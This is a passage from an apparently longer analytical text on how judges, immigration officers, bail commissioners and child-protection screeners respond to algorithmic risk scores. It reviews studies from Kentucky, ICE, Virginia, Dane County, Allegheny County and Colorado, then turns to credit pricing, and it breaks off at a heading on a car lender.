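Stevenson's explanation is habit. Judges had set bail in their own way for years, and a law that let them override the recommendation with a few words gave them little reason to change permanently. This explanation is also compatible with the other possible motives for following the advice. A judge who followed it out of respect for the legislature, or to avoid having to give a reason, might gradually have learned that overriding it had no consequences.

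If the judges were seeking protection from blame, that protection may have weakened. A judge can plausibly blame a new law in its first months, but voters may be less forgiving after several years, especially if a released defendant has committed a serious crime. Albright cites Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that judges set harsher bail after an unrelated local defendant is arrested for a violent crime. Nobody has shown that such cases caused the decline in Kentucky.

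Judges might also have learned from one-sided experience. A judge who releases more people will see more missed court dates and new arrests, even if the failure rate stays the same. The judge never sees how people kept in jail would have behaved. A judge who counts only the failures will conclude that the recommendations were too lenient.

Two changes in 2013 make the later years hard to compare with 2011. In July, Kentucky replaced its checklist with the Public Safety Assessment, so the risk levels no longer described the same groups of people. The state also started a programme that automatically released people with low scores who had been arrested for certain misdemeanours, without a judge's decision (Albright 2025). Release rates that include these defendants understate how far judges retreated. Leaving them out makes the remaining cases more serious on average, so the release rate would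 fall even if judges' thresholds had not changed.

### Differences between judges and counties

According to the American Constitution Society's brief, individual judges varied very widely in how closely they followed the recommendations. An average rise of 4 points could mean that nearly every judge's release rate rose slightly, or that a quarter of judges raised theirs by 16 points and the rest didn't change. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* reports that counties also differ widely in how often defendants stay in jail, and that nearly 60% of Kentucky cases are subject to money bail.

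Albright's main estimates account for fixed differences between judges and counties, so they do not simply reflect greater leniency in some places. But they are averages, so they are little help in explaining why one judge followed the advice and another did not. If judges followed it to avoid blame, those with the most to fear from a bad release, such as judges in closely contested seats, should have followed it most closely. Electoral pressure should matter less if they followed it out of respect for the legislature.

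A statewide average cannot show whether the fade came from a slow drift by every judge or sharp reversals by a few. A slow drift would fit Stevenson's account of returning habits, while sharp reversals would suggest local causes, such as a notorious crime or a newly elected judge.

### When immigration officers lost the option to release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made the reverse change to its own risk tool on 5 June 2017. ICE officers use the tool when deciding whether to detain someone during immigration proceedings. Until then it could recommend release, detention or referral to a supervisor. ICE removed the release option and cut referrals by two-thirds, and the tool then recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

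*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions made shortly before and after that date. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. The drop was sudden, so a gradual change in who was being arrested is unlikely to explain it, but any other order issued at the same time could have contributed.

Before the change, officers overrode recommendations to release well over half the time but almost never overrode recommendations to detain. Afterwards, they overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often, even though many more people now received them. When officers did order a release, supervisors became more likely to overrule them.

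This asymmetry fits McLaughlin and Spiess's model, which predicts that blame makes advice to detain more influential than advice to release. It also fits a simpler explanation, that officers were obeying their employer. Kentucky's judges are independent and could override a recommendation without asking anyone, but ICE officers answer to supervisors. Hausman suggests that this hierarchy may have given the tool's recommendations more weight.

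The ICE study is weaker evidence than Albright's about the effect of recommendations alone, because the agency changed the tool's flight-risk scores at the same time. Some officers may have detained more people because the new scores made them seem more likely to flee, and Hausman cannot measure how much of the drop came from the new scores rather than the missing recommendation.

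## Virginia sentencing: a tool meant to lengthen sentences

After ICE stopped its tool from recommending release, officers detained more people, as the agency presumably intended. But in Virginia, sentences for rape fell after judges received a tool that could only raise the recommended maximum sentence for that crime.

Megan Stevenson, who had tracked the Kentucky reform, and the economist Jennifer Doleac discovered this while studying two risk tools that Virginia introduced in the early 2000s. Their 2019 paper, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, reported results for both. The pair later published the findings on sex offenders in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2023) and a revised study of sentencing in 2024 under the original title.

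### Two tools and a ticked box

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free prison beds, the legislature also set a goal of diverting the lowest-risk quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. The tool for choosing them came into use statewide in July 2002. It applies to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who have no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. It predicts whether someone will be convicted of another felony within three years by adding up points for age, sex, criminal record and, until 2013, employment and marriage. People who score below a cut-off receive a recommendation for diversion, which means probation or, for those facing prison, possibly a shorter term in jail.

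The sex-offender tool, introduced in July 2001, covers rape and sexual assault. Scores above its three cut-offs raise the top of the recommended range by 50%, 100% or 300%. If the range for a rape were 5 to 10 years, a score above the first cut-off would raise the top to 15 years, and a score above the last would raise it to 40. A score below the first cut-off would leave the range unchanged.

A probation officer or prosecutor fills in the worksheets, and the judge receives them with a cover page showing the recommended range. The boxes for the risk tool are beneath the range. The nonviolent form has one, labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", and the sex-offender form has one for each increase. Judges can find the points total on a later page, but no page gives a probability of reoffending. They can depart from the guidelines if they write down a reason. A judge who diverts a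 low-risk nonviolent offender is following the guidelines and doesn't have to write one.

### A gap at each cut-off

Stevenson and Doleac used regression discontinuity to test whether the boxes affected sentencing. Judges were about 6 percentage points less likely to incarcerate nonviolent offenders who scored just below the diversion cut-off than those just above it, and gave them sentences about 23% shorter. Judges were also about 6 percentage points more likely to incarcerate sex offenders who scored just above the first cut-off than those just below it, and gave them sentences about 34% longer. People just above and just below the cut-offs had similar ages and records, and the researchers found no sign that staff had adjusted scores to move anyone across.

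The two percentages for sentence length partly repeat the results for incarceration. This is because Stevenson and Doleac measured length on a scale that can include sentences of zero months, and on which a change from one year to zero counts as an enormous reduction. In the online appendix to the published study (2023), they also measured the nonviolent gap in months. It was 1.75 months, about 16% of the average sentence of 10.7 months.

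A gap at a cut-off could arise because judges became more lenient towards people just below it, stricter with people just above it, or both. To find the overall effect, the researchers used difference-in-differences, with ineligible defendants as the comparison group.

The published estimates show no clear overall effect for nonviolent offenders. Incarceration rose by 1 percentage point, sentences lengthened by about 4%, and the share of people with a new felony conviction within three years rose by 0.8 percentage points, but all three changes could be due to chance.

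Judges apparently took the lack of a recommendation for diversion as a warning. They diverted 44% of the defendants who were recommended for it and 16% of the others. In the working paper, sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. The legislature had asked only for the shorter sentences. As with Green and Chen's bail decisions, sentences came to depend more on risk while the average hardly changed, so these results don't suggest that judges became more tolerant of risk in general.

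### Shorter sentences for rape

The sex-offender tool is more likely to have loosened sentencing for rape. After it was introduced, the share of people convicted of rape who went to jail or prison fell by 5 percentage points, from about 96%, and sentences fell by about 24% on the researchers' scale. The fall began soon after the tool arrived. But Virginia had only about 250 rape convictions a year, so the estimates are imprecise, and the fall in incarceration could have been from under 2 points to over 8.

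Sexual assault made up about two-thirds of sex-offence convictions. The working paper left these cases out because Virginia had started using the risk score to calculate the recommended sentence itself. The 2023 article reports that, in contrast to rape cases, judges incarcerated more people and gave them longer sentences. It attributes the difference to the guidelines, since Virginia had raised both the minimum and the maximum for sexual assault but only the maximum for rape. The leniency therefore applies to about a third of the people the tool covered.

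Much of the reported 24% may also come from the few people who avoided incarceration. Suppose that 5 in every 100 people convicted of rape would have received one year but instead received no jail or prison time. On the researchers' scale, that change alone would count as a fall of about 16%, although the average sentence would be less than a month shorter. The drop in incarceration is the clearer finding, and most people convicted of rape may have served nearly as long as before.

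### Beliefs or blame

Stevenson and Doleac consider two explanations. The tool might have taught judges that people convicted of rape were less dangerous than they had thought. Or it might have protected judges from blame, as in Albright's model of the Kentucky reform. A judge who gives a light sentence to someone who then reoffends can point to the low score as a second opinion. Stevenson and Doleac call this blame explanation the "Willie Horton" hypothesis, after an offender who appeared in political attack ads in the 1980s.

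They favour the second explanation, which several judges had suggested to them in interviews. They also cite Aaron Persky, a judge whom voters recalled after he gave a Stanford student six months in jail for sexual assault. Their main argument against the idea that judges' beliefs changed is that the form only ranked defendants. It didn't include how often people convicted of rape reoffend, so judges had no obvious reason to lower their estimate of the average risk.

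However, a ranking can reduce incarceration without changing the average estimate or the threshold, just as the printouts in Kline's trial could have led doctors to discharge more patients. A judge who had thought everyone convicted of rape too dangerous to spare from prison might use the form to identify the less dangerous ones.

Judges were already incarcerating 96% of people convicted of rape, so better sorting could keep some out of prison but could hardly send more there. Among nonviolent offenders, about 79% went to jail or prison before the tool, so the overall rate could more easily have risen or fallen, but it did not clearly change. Sorting explains a general shortening of prison terms less well, because judges could have lengthened the terms of people with high scores. But if most of the fall came from people who avoided incarceration, there may have been little general shortening.

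Protection from blame could also explain the same facts. A judge has more to fear from a lenient sentence for rape than from one for theft, so a second opinion is more useful in a rape case. But judges would have less protection in Virginia than in Kentucky. Kentucky's legislature recommended releasing people, whereas a Virginia judge could point only to unticked boxes and a recommended range that had not changed.

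Only the blame explanation involves loosening, and the sentencing records can't show whether it is right. Besides asking judges for their own estimates of risk, researchers could show some judges the score privately and keep it out of the case file. The score could still inform those judges, but they couldn't use it as an excuse. Researchers could also compare sentences at different points in a judge's term. Virginia's legislature votes on reappointing each judge every eight years, so if judges want protection, low scores should lead to the most leniency shortly before a vote.

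Such a test would have to include prosecutors. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors can see the risk results while they negotiate. The chief prosecutors are also elected. Some of the leniency may have begun with prosecutors who felt safer offering a deal.

It is also unclear whether the lighter sentences endangered anyone. Stevenson and Doleac did not estimate the effect on reoffending by sex offenders, because most were in prison for all the years the data covered.

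### Young defendants with high scores

Judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, whom the nonviolent tool rated as risky. Being under 30 adds 13 points to the score, while five or more previous terms in jail or prison add 9. Yet in the published results, defendants under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than those of older defendants with the same score, recommended sentence and judge. In the working paper, judges were also 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert them, whether or not the form recommended diversion.

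The score treats youth only as a sign of danger. Courts have traditionally also treated it as a reason for mercy, on the grounds that young people are impulsive and less to blame. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, warn that judges who rely on a score may never weigh the danger against the case for mercy. Virginia's judges evidently did some weighing, because the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration relative to older ones by less than full compliance would have. The actual increase was about 4 points, compared with 8 to 16 points in the published simulations of full compliance, depending on how the researchers defined compliance.

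A judge who thinks jail harms a 19-year-old more than a 40-year-old, or that the 19-year-old deserves it less, has a higher acceptance threshold for the 19-year-old. Someone who saw only the scores and sentences might conclude that the judge had underestimated the danger.

That mistake is hard to rule out completely because nobody recorded the judges' estimates. Stevenson and Doleac built a more elaborate risk score, and accounting for it barely changed the gap between young and old. But their score was hardly more accurate than Virginia's, so judges may still have seen, or thought they saw, signs of lower risk that neither score captured. The long tradition of leniency towards the young is the stronger reason to think that judges had a different aim.

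Judges did not always use their discretion in favour of disadvantaged defendants. Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than those the same judges gave other defendants with the same scores and recommended sentences.

### Declining use of the scores

Many people fear that daily users of risk tools will gradually stop thinking for themselves and do whatever the tool recommends. Stevenson and Doleac tested in two ways how the nonviolent tool's influence changed over time.

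They first remeasured the gap in sentences at the diversion cut-off for each overlapping two-year period. If judges were relying on the box more and more, the gap should have widened. It was largest in the tool's first two years, from July 2002 to June 2004, and was already smaller in the period starting a year later. In most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero.

They also tracked the share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted, starting with the pilot courts in 1998. It fell gradually, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017.

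Each measure has a weakness. A judge who started looking at the points total instead of just the box would respond less sharply at the cut-off while relying on the tool more. The share diverted could have fallen because the low-risk group changed when Virginia raised the cut-off slightly in 2004 and revised the tool in 2013. But growing deference should have raised the share diverted, and it fell. The fall also counts against normalization, because judges became less willing to keep people labeled low-risk out of jail or prison.

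Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the tool was most noticeable when it was new and training sessions reminded judges to use it, or that judges tried it and did not find it useful. Its limited accuracy gave judges some reason to doubt its usefulness. Given one person who went on to commit another felony and one who did not, the tool rates the first as riskier only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The researchers attribute this partly to similarities among the defendants, who were all convicted of low-level nonviolent offences.

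These findings concern an advisory box on a paper form, which judges could ignore without giving a reason. Deference might develop differently where overriding a tool takes effort or brings a penalty.

### How judges say they use the tool

Some judges never relied much on the tool. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan (2020) surveyed Virginia's judges and found that a strong majority thought sentencing in eligible cases should take the risk of reoffending into account, but a sizeable minority were very uncomfortable with the tool. One wrote of paying little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." According to figures that Stevenson and Doleac cite from the same research group, half of judges always or almost always considered the tool's results, while 38% relied primarily on their own experience.

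Some judges may not have known the tool well. Garrett and Monahan report that there was almost no training on risk assessment, and San Quentin News, in *Risk assessment tools designed against youth offenders*, cites a survey in which only 29% of Virginia judges were very familiar with their tool.

Sentencing in the year to June 2016 varied as much as the survey answers. Individual judges gave alternative sentences to between 7% and 85% of their low-risk offenders. Overall, 42% of low-risk offenders and 23% of higher-risk ones received an alternative. That difference doesn't measure the box's influence, because judges could see the criminal records behind the scores and might have made the same distinction without the box.

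Some of that variation may come from differences in the alternatives to imprisonment available to each court. A strong majority of the judges surveyed said they lacked adequate alternatives, and Stevenson and Doleac cite research suggesting that judges divert more low-risk offenders in counties with options such as mental health treatment. A judge who believes a low score may still send the defendant to jail because the county has no treatment programme, and that decision would appear in the records as a rejected recommendation.

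## Field trials that showed or withheld the score: bail hearings and child-abuse hotlines

Kentucky and Virginia introduced their tools statewide, so researchers had to estimate what judges would have done without them. A field trial avoids that problem by showing the score in a random selection of real cases and withholding it in the rest. Researchers have run such trials with a bail commissioner in Wisconsin and with Colorado teams that screen child-abuse reports.

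### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, which includes Madison, people jailed after an arrest get a short hearing. A judicial officer called a commissioner chooses between a signature bond, which lets the person leave without paying, and cash bail. Wisconsin's procedure for holding someone without bail is so burdensome that nobody uses it. A commissioner who wants to avoid a near-automatic release instead sets cash bail, knowing a high amount may keep the person in jail.

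From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School tested the Public Safety Assessment. Staff calculated the assessment for every case but gave the commissioner a printout only if the case number was even. The software blocked printing for odd-numbered cases.

The printout gave separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, and a flag for an elevated risk of violent crime. It also listed the age and criminal history used to calculate the scores and recommended either a signature bond or cash bail. A separate formula produced the recommendation, taking local policy and resources into account. The trial therefore tested the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history together.

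Everyone in the courtroom knew about the printout. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer had copies, and the commissioner often asked them to explain why they disagreed with it. He usually mentioned it when he announced his decision. If people follow a tool because it protects them from blame, the commissioner could have had that protection, at least when he agreed with the tool.

### Small changes in opposite directions

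*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's first year. In each group, with and without the printout, 705 people received a signature bond, or about 75%.

Although those totals were equal, decisions changed at some risk scores. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) examined 2,262 hearings from the same year, including repeat arrests. The printout made signature bonds more common for people with new-arrest scores of 2 or 3 and less common for those with scores of 4 to 6. Green and Chen's bail experiment found a similar pattern, with detention rising more steeply with risk when people saw a percentage.

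The full trial confirmed the shift. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that among people with a new-arrest score of 5, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout, compared with 58% when he did not. Most of the difference was in cash bail of $500 or less, which 30% received with the printout and 19% without it.

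Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, reanalyzed the 1,891 first arrests and found that the commissioner went against the tool's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Providing the printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, eliminating fewer than one in five disagreements. When the two differed, the tool's recommendation was usually harsher than his decision.

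Greiner and colleagues also report that the printout cut the variance in bail amounts by about half. This is weak evidence that a shared figure reduces scatter, because bail amounts ranged from zero to $1 million and variance depends heavily on the largest values. In groups of 1,131 hearings, two extra bails of $1 million would be enough to produce the whole difference.

### Whether the decisions became more accurate

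Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as a mistake if the commissioner gives a signature bond to someone who is then arrested again, or demands cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond. Nobody can directly observe whether cash bail was needless, because the person never gets the signature bond.

Randomization gets round this. The two groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If more of them receive one in the group with printouts, fewer of them can have faced cash bail. The counts that Imai and colleagues published show how this works:

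| Decision and outcome | Without printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest | 211 | 202 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 | 503 |
| Cash bail | 238 | 243 |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

With the printout, 53.1% of people received a signature bond and had no new arrest, compared with 52.4% without it, so needless cash bail was about 0.7 percentage points less common. Signature bonds followed by a new arrest were also slightly less common with the printout, at 21.3% compared with 22.4%. Together, that is just under two fewer mistakes per hundred cases, but the margin of error is roughly seven either way.

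Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant change in accuracy, using slightly updated data and a more refined method. They present their results as an illustration of the method because they had only about 40% of the trial's cases. A modest improvement or decline in accuracy is still possible.

The researchers also estimated that more people would have faced needless cash bail if the commissioner had always followed the recommendation. The commissioner's decisions were clearly better only if a needless cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as a signature bond followed by an arrest. In the formula for the acceptance threshold, that means accepting any risk below 64%. At lower thresholds the comparison was inconclusive, and the recommendation was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tested. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the commissioner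 when given the same information that the assessment uses.

In the final results, which covered all 30 months with two years of follow-up, Danser and colleagues found new criminal activity in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They also found no significant effect on missed hearings, violent crime, days in jail or racial fairness.

Jason Hanson, the commissioner who heard the overwhelming majority of the cases, had not expected this. In December 2019 he told the researchers that the assessment was the best tool he had and that it improved his decisions. When they asked how he would react if it had no effect on outcomes, he said, "I'd be astonished." The county expanded its use of the assessment before learning whether it affected outcomes. According to a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial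 initial appearance*, the county began printing it for all eligible defendants in custody on 3 January 2020.

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. First, the assessment did not separate people well, since those with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. Second, bail seems to have made little difference to behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not under a stricter condition such as low cash bail.

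If bail deters so few people, even a commissioner with perfect foresight could hardly have lowered the arrest rate by setting bail differently. Weak deterrence does not explain why accuracy also failed to improve, and the weak scores are a more likely reason. Ben-Michael and colleagues measure only whether cash bail went to the people who would have been arrested on a signature bond, and better information could have improved that even if bail deterred nobody.

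### Selective reading of the printout

Hanson told the researchers that he began with the printout's score for missing court and any recent missed hearings, because Wisconsin law ties the amount of bail to making sure the person appears. He then checked for pending cases, which the prosecutor did not always know about, and only then looked at the new-arrest score. He paid little attention to the violence flag and gave the recommendation less weight than the scores. He suspected that the recommendation came from a local debate that people had too little time to prepare for, rather than from evidence.

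Another Dane County judge, Nicholas McNamara, read the printouts when he reviewed bail later in a case. He too looked at the scores and the history behind them and paid little attention to the flag or the recommendation. Few of his colleagues consulted the printouts at these reviews.

On these accounts, the printout worked mainly by giving the judge information, whereas judges in Kentucky already had the risk level before the new advice was added. But among defendants with the violence flag, the printout reduced the use of signature bonds by 15 percentage points, even though Hanson said he largely ignored the flag. Greiner and colleagues suggest that he may have been reacting to the long criminal history shown clearly on the same page.

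An official can also use an assessment to settle a case that could go either way. PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases, one involving a fight with his fiancée. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash. The official deciding the case called it "a close call" and ordered a signature bond, in line with the assessment. The assessment may have slightly lowered the official's estimate of the risk, or the official may have wanted protection from blame.

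### One person who saw both kinds of case

The trial's main weakness is that one person, Hanson, made nearly all the decisions, both with and without the printout. He said that as he became familiar with the assessment, he got better at guessing what it would have shown in cases where he had no printout. He couldn't be sure of these guesses because the staff who prepared the assessments searched more records than he could. But if he applied what he had learned to every case, his decisions in the two groups would have become more alike, and the trial would have understated the printout's effect.

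People arrested more than once create a similar problem. The trial randomized cases rather than people, so Hanson could have remembered someone's scores from an earlier hearing. Analyzing only first arrests avoids this but discards data. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility*, a later paper from the same research programme, includes the repeat arrests. Its analysis has to account for people re-entering the trial only if they are arrested again, which may depend on the earlier bail decision.

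Raji and Liu (2025) raise a different objection in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. A trial that shows judges the score in only half of cases may underestimate its effect when a court uses it every time. People like to treat similar cases consistently, so a judge in such a trial may give the score little weight even when it is available, and rely on information that is always there.

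In their model, the judge's willingness to follow the tool depends on how often the judge sees it. Suppose that in 20 of every 100 cases, the tool would recommend cash bail and the judge would otherwise choose a signature bond. Suppose also that the judge follows the tool in 10% of these disagreements, plus 0.4 percentage points for every 1% of cases that come with a printout. If half the cases have printouts, the judge follows the tool 30% of the time, and the measured effect is 6 extra cash bails per 100 cases. If every case has one, the judge follows the tool 50% of the time, and the effect is 10.

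A trial that shows the printout in half of cases can also overestimate the effect of showing it in every case. A judge may have a limited capacity to act on "high risk" warnings and respond less as they accumulate, and would see twice as many if every case had a printout. Raji and Liu also consider a judge who loses trust after seeing the tool make mistakes.

To test how much this could matter, they used their models to simulate judges deciding the Dane County cases. Changing how often each judge saw the score altered the measured effect by up to ten times for non-white women but made little difference for white men. Because the simulated judges follow the models' assumptions, the simulation cannot show that Hanson behaved that way. The estimates for non-white women are also unstable because only 154 of the 1,891 cases involved them.

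Imai and colleagues tested whether earlier cases affected later decisions and found no significant sign of it. Raji and Liu reply that the test could not have detected the problem they describe, because it shuffles the order of the printouts, and in any order Hanson would soon have seen them in about half of his cases. They recommend assigning some judges to see the score in all or most of their cases and others to see it rarely or never. This design needs several judges, but in Dane County one judge did almost all the work.

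The existing data could still provide a partial check. If Hanson was learning from the printouts, his decisions without them should have moved towards the recommendations over the 30 months. If he was losing interest in the recommendations, as Virginia's judges may have done, his decisions *with* the printouts should have moved away from them.

Neither problem accounts for the changes in bail decisions. Carry-over from one case to the next would have hidden part of the effect, yet a 13-point difference remained at a score of 5. Carry-over is a more serious problem for the finding that outcomes did not change, because learning from the scores could have improved decisions in both groups. But Hanson could not have learned much about who would miss court from scores that hardly predicted it.

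The same series of experiments included a trial in four Utah counties, where judges made the first bail decision from files on a screen, without a hearing. *Triage Score* (2026) explains that the researchers could see everything each judge saw, which was not possible in Dane County, where lawyers also made spoken arguments.

### Court reforms that included a score

Evidence from other courts looks more favourable, but mostly comes from reforms that changed several things at once. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* reports that Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants after its reforms, with no increase in missed court dates or new charges. The county changed other policies along with the assessment. It had also used a different risk tool before 2014, so the evaluation does not compare having a score with having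 none.

The economists CarlyWill Sloan, George Naufal and Heather Caspers compared people booked into a large Texas county's jail just before and just after the county adopted a risk score. After the change, more people were able to leave jail without paying bail, and detention fell, mainly among poorer defendants. Violent offending before trial did not rise, though there were weak signs of a small increase in nonviolent offending. But the study estimates the effect of the whole policy, and a court that adopts a score to release more people may also tell its judges to release more.

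Jodi Viljoen and colleagues pooled studies of this sort in a 2019 meta-analysis. Where courts and agencies adopted risk tools, detention and other restrictive placements became slightly less common, especially for low-risk people, and reoffending fell slightly. Neither result remained statistically significant after the researchers removed the studies most at risk of bias.

In Dane County, individual decisions changed but the average stayed the same. Where releases rose, as they did at first in Kentucky, officials had usually also decided that more people should go free. A score can help a court choose whom to release, but these studies give little reason to think showing one makes judges accept more risk overall.

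### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Child-protection workers also have to judge risk quickly when someone reports suspected abuse or neglect. They decide whether to send an investigator, and if they don't, they accept a risk. Since 2016, workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a 1-to-20 score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses past records to predict whether a child will be removed from home within two years. AUT's *Algorithm sensitive to child injury risk* (2020) reports that children the tool identifies as at risk are also much more likely to be hospitalized for injury, abuse or self-harm.

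A software fault miscalculated some of the tool's inputs for a time, so workers saw wrong scores for some children. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova realized that they could use this accident to tell whether workers were following the score or the facts of the case. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), they compared the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have produced.

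The workers' decisions changed after the tool arrived, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was wrong. This was true even where an override needed a supervisor's approval, which should have discouraged them from relying on their own judgement.

The result contrasts with the hospital experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which a biased AI model made clinicians' diagnoses much less accurate. One likely reason is that the Allegheny workers knew what the caller had alleged and could look up the family's history, so a low score for a family with an alarming record would have seemed odd. Clinicians interpreting an ambiguous case have less to check a prediction against. The comparison is not exact, because nobody assigned the Allegheny errors at random, and families with wrong scores may have differed in other ways. The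 workers were also only less likely to follow a wrong score, and did not necessarily catch every error.

### A randomized trial with screening teams

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested whether good scores protect children, which the Allegheny study of how workers treated bad scores did not show. Their trial ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children.

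Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. One member read out the allegation, others looked up the family's records, and the team had to decide unanimously whether to investigate. They sent an investigator in about 30% of cases. The researchers randomly assigned households to the tool, and a family kept its assignment if someone reported it again. For families assigned to the tool, someone also looked up each child's score after hearing the allegation.

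Like the Allegheny tool, this one predicted removal from home within two years and gave a score from 1 to 20. A corner of the screen also showed the probability, which was under 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. Going from 15 to 20 therefore more than triples the risk. Workers knew that the scale was uneven, but they appear to have discussed only the score, so the trial mostly tested the effect of a points score rather than a percentage.

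The tool gave no recommendation, and workers did not have to consult it. Their notes show that they consulted it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

### More careful choices, with the same number of investigations

Showing the score shifted investigations towards children who were coming to harm and away from those in better health. It did not change the overall rate of investigation. It also did not increase investigations of children with high scores, although one would expect an increase if the teams had simply followed the number.

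Hospital records suggest that children benefited when teams could see the score. Admissions for injuries were 21% lower among these children. Grimon and Mills also combined six measures, including injuries, emergency admissions and drug-related visits, into an index of harm, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower for the same group. For comparison, children the county removed from home during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than other children.

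The evidence for that improvement is encouraging but not strong. The 95% confidence interval for the index runs from almost no effect to about twice the estimate. The researchers chose the six measures in advance, but not the way of combining them into the index. They also report that the share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by about 60%, but they had not planned this comparison, and it involves fewer than 50 children.

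The score helped even though the teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that it changed what the teams talked about, because it summarized the family's history and left more time to ask what was new. The notes contained more discussion of family structure and of changes in the family's circumstances, and the gains were concentrated in complicated cases.

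The score is also not always a good guide to whether to investigate. A family with a long record may score 20, but the agency should not investigate if the new report describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect. A child with no record may have a low score, but a clear allegation of sexual abuse requires an investigation. Before the trial, workers practised on examples like these. They may have learned to consider how much a visit would help, while the tool predicted only how likely a removal was.

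The score did change decisions about Black children in the direction its level would suggest. Teams investigated Black children much more often than other children when the score was withheld, but when it was shown, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children, with no detectable increase in harm. Seeing the score may have corrected exaggerated fears, but the sample included only about 170 Black children, roughly 4% of the total.

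The Colorado trial has the same weakness as the one in Dane County. The same pool of about 170 workers discussed families with and without scores. If workers learned from the tool to ask better questions, they could have asked them about families without scores too, and the trial would have understated the tool's benefit. Grimon and Mills mention a similar trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues at another agency, which found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. That trial could not measure the effect on children's health because of disruption from COVID and a different way of randomizing.

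### Why the two trials might differ

Dane County's scores came mostly from criminal history, which Hanson could partly look up himself and which the lawyers argued about in front of him. The Colorado score also came from records that workers could consult, but it left out an important fact, the current allegation. The workers knew about the allegation and knew that the score omitted it, so it was clear what they had to add after reading the score.

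Hanson and the Colorado teams also decided under different conditions. Hanson had a recommendation in front of him, heard each case in about three to seven minutes and then had to announce his decision in public. The Colorado teams met in private, had no recommendation and needed everyone's agreement. Discussion might keep one person's first reaction to a number from deciding the case, though a team can also follow whoever speaks first. Grimon and Mills found that larger teams reduced disparities between groups of children more than smaller ones did, but the county did not assign workers to teams at random.

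The two decisions also differ in how much they can change outcomes. The Harvard researchers estimated that bail changes the behavior of few people in Dane County, so choosing better cases for it could hardly reduce crime. An investigator who visits the right family may prevent an injury. Better choices about which families to visit could therefore improve outcomes in Colorado even if the score influenced the teams no more than the printout influenced Hanson.

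Neither trial recorded anyone's own estimate of the risk, so neither can show directly whether acceptance thresholds moved. Colorado's steady investigation rate is especially hard to interpret because the agency did not have time to visit every family. That limit could have kept the rate near 30% even if the scores had made workers more or less willing to leave a risk uninvestigated.

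## Credit scores and insurance underwriting

Unlike a child-protection team, which either sends an investigator or doesn't, a lender with doubts about an applicant can change the terms by charging more interest, lending less or asking for a larger deposit. Credit scores, which rank people by how likely they are to miss payments, make this practical on a large scale. A lender that sets terms by score may accept risks it used to refuse, even if its staff are as cautious as before.

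### Pricing a risk instead of refusing it

Suppose a bank lends $10,000 for a year, and the money and paperwork cost it $500. If it charges everyone 8% interest, it gains $300 (G) when the borrower repays. When the borrower defaults, it loses $7,200 (L) on average, after recovering what it can. The acceptance threshold, G/(G + L), is 300/7,500, or 4%, so the bank should refuse anyone whose chance of default is higher than that.

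If the bank charges riskier applicants 13%, its gain from a repaid loan rises to $800, and the threshold becomes 800/8,000, or 10%. Out of 100 borrowers with a 10% risk, the 90 who repay bring in $72,000, which covers the $72,000 lost on the other ten.

This is loosening by policy. The bank's estimates of risk and its loss on each default are the same as before, but it accepts more risk because it earns more from the borrowers who repay. Lending this way can be sound business if the estimates are right, but if 12 borrowers in 100 default instead of 10, the bank loses an average of $160 per loan. The higher interest rate can push defaults above the estimate, because it makes the loan harder to repay and may drive safer applicants to other lenders. It also does not help the borrowers who default, even when it covers the bank's losses.

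### A car lender that adopted scoring

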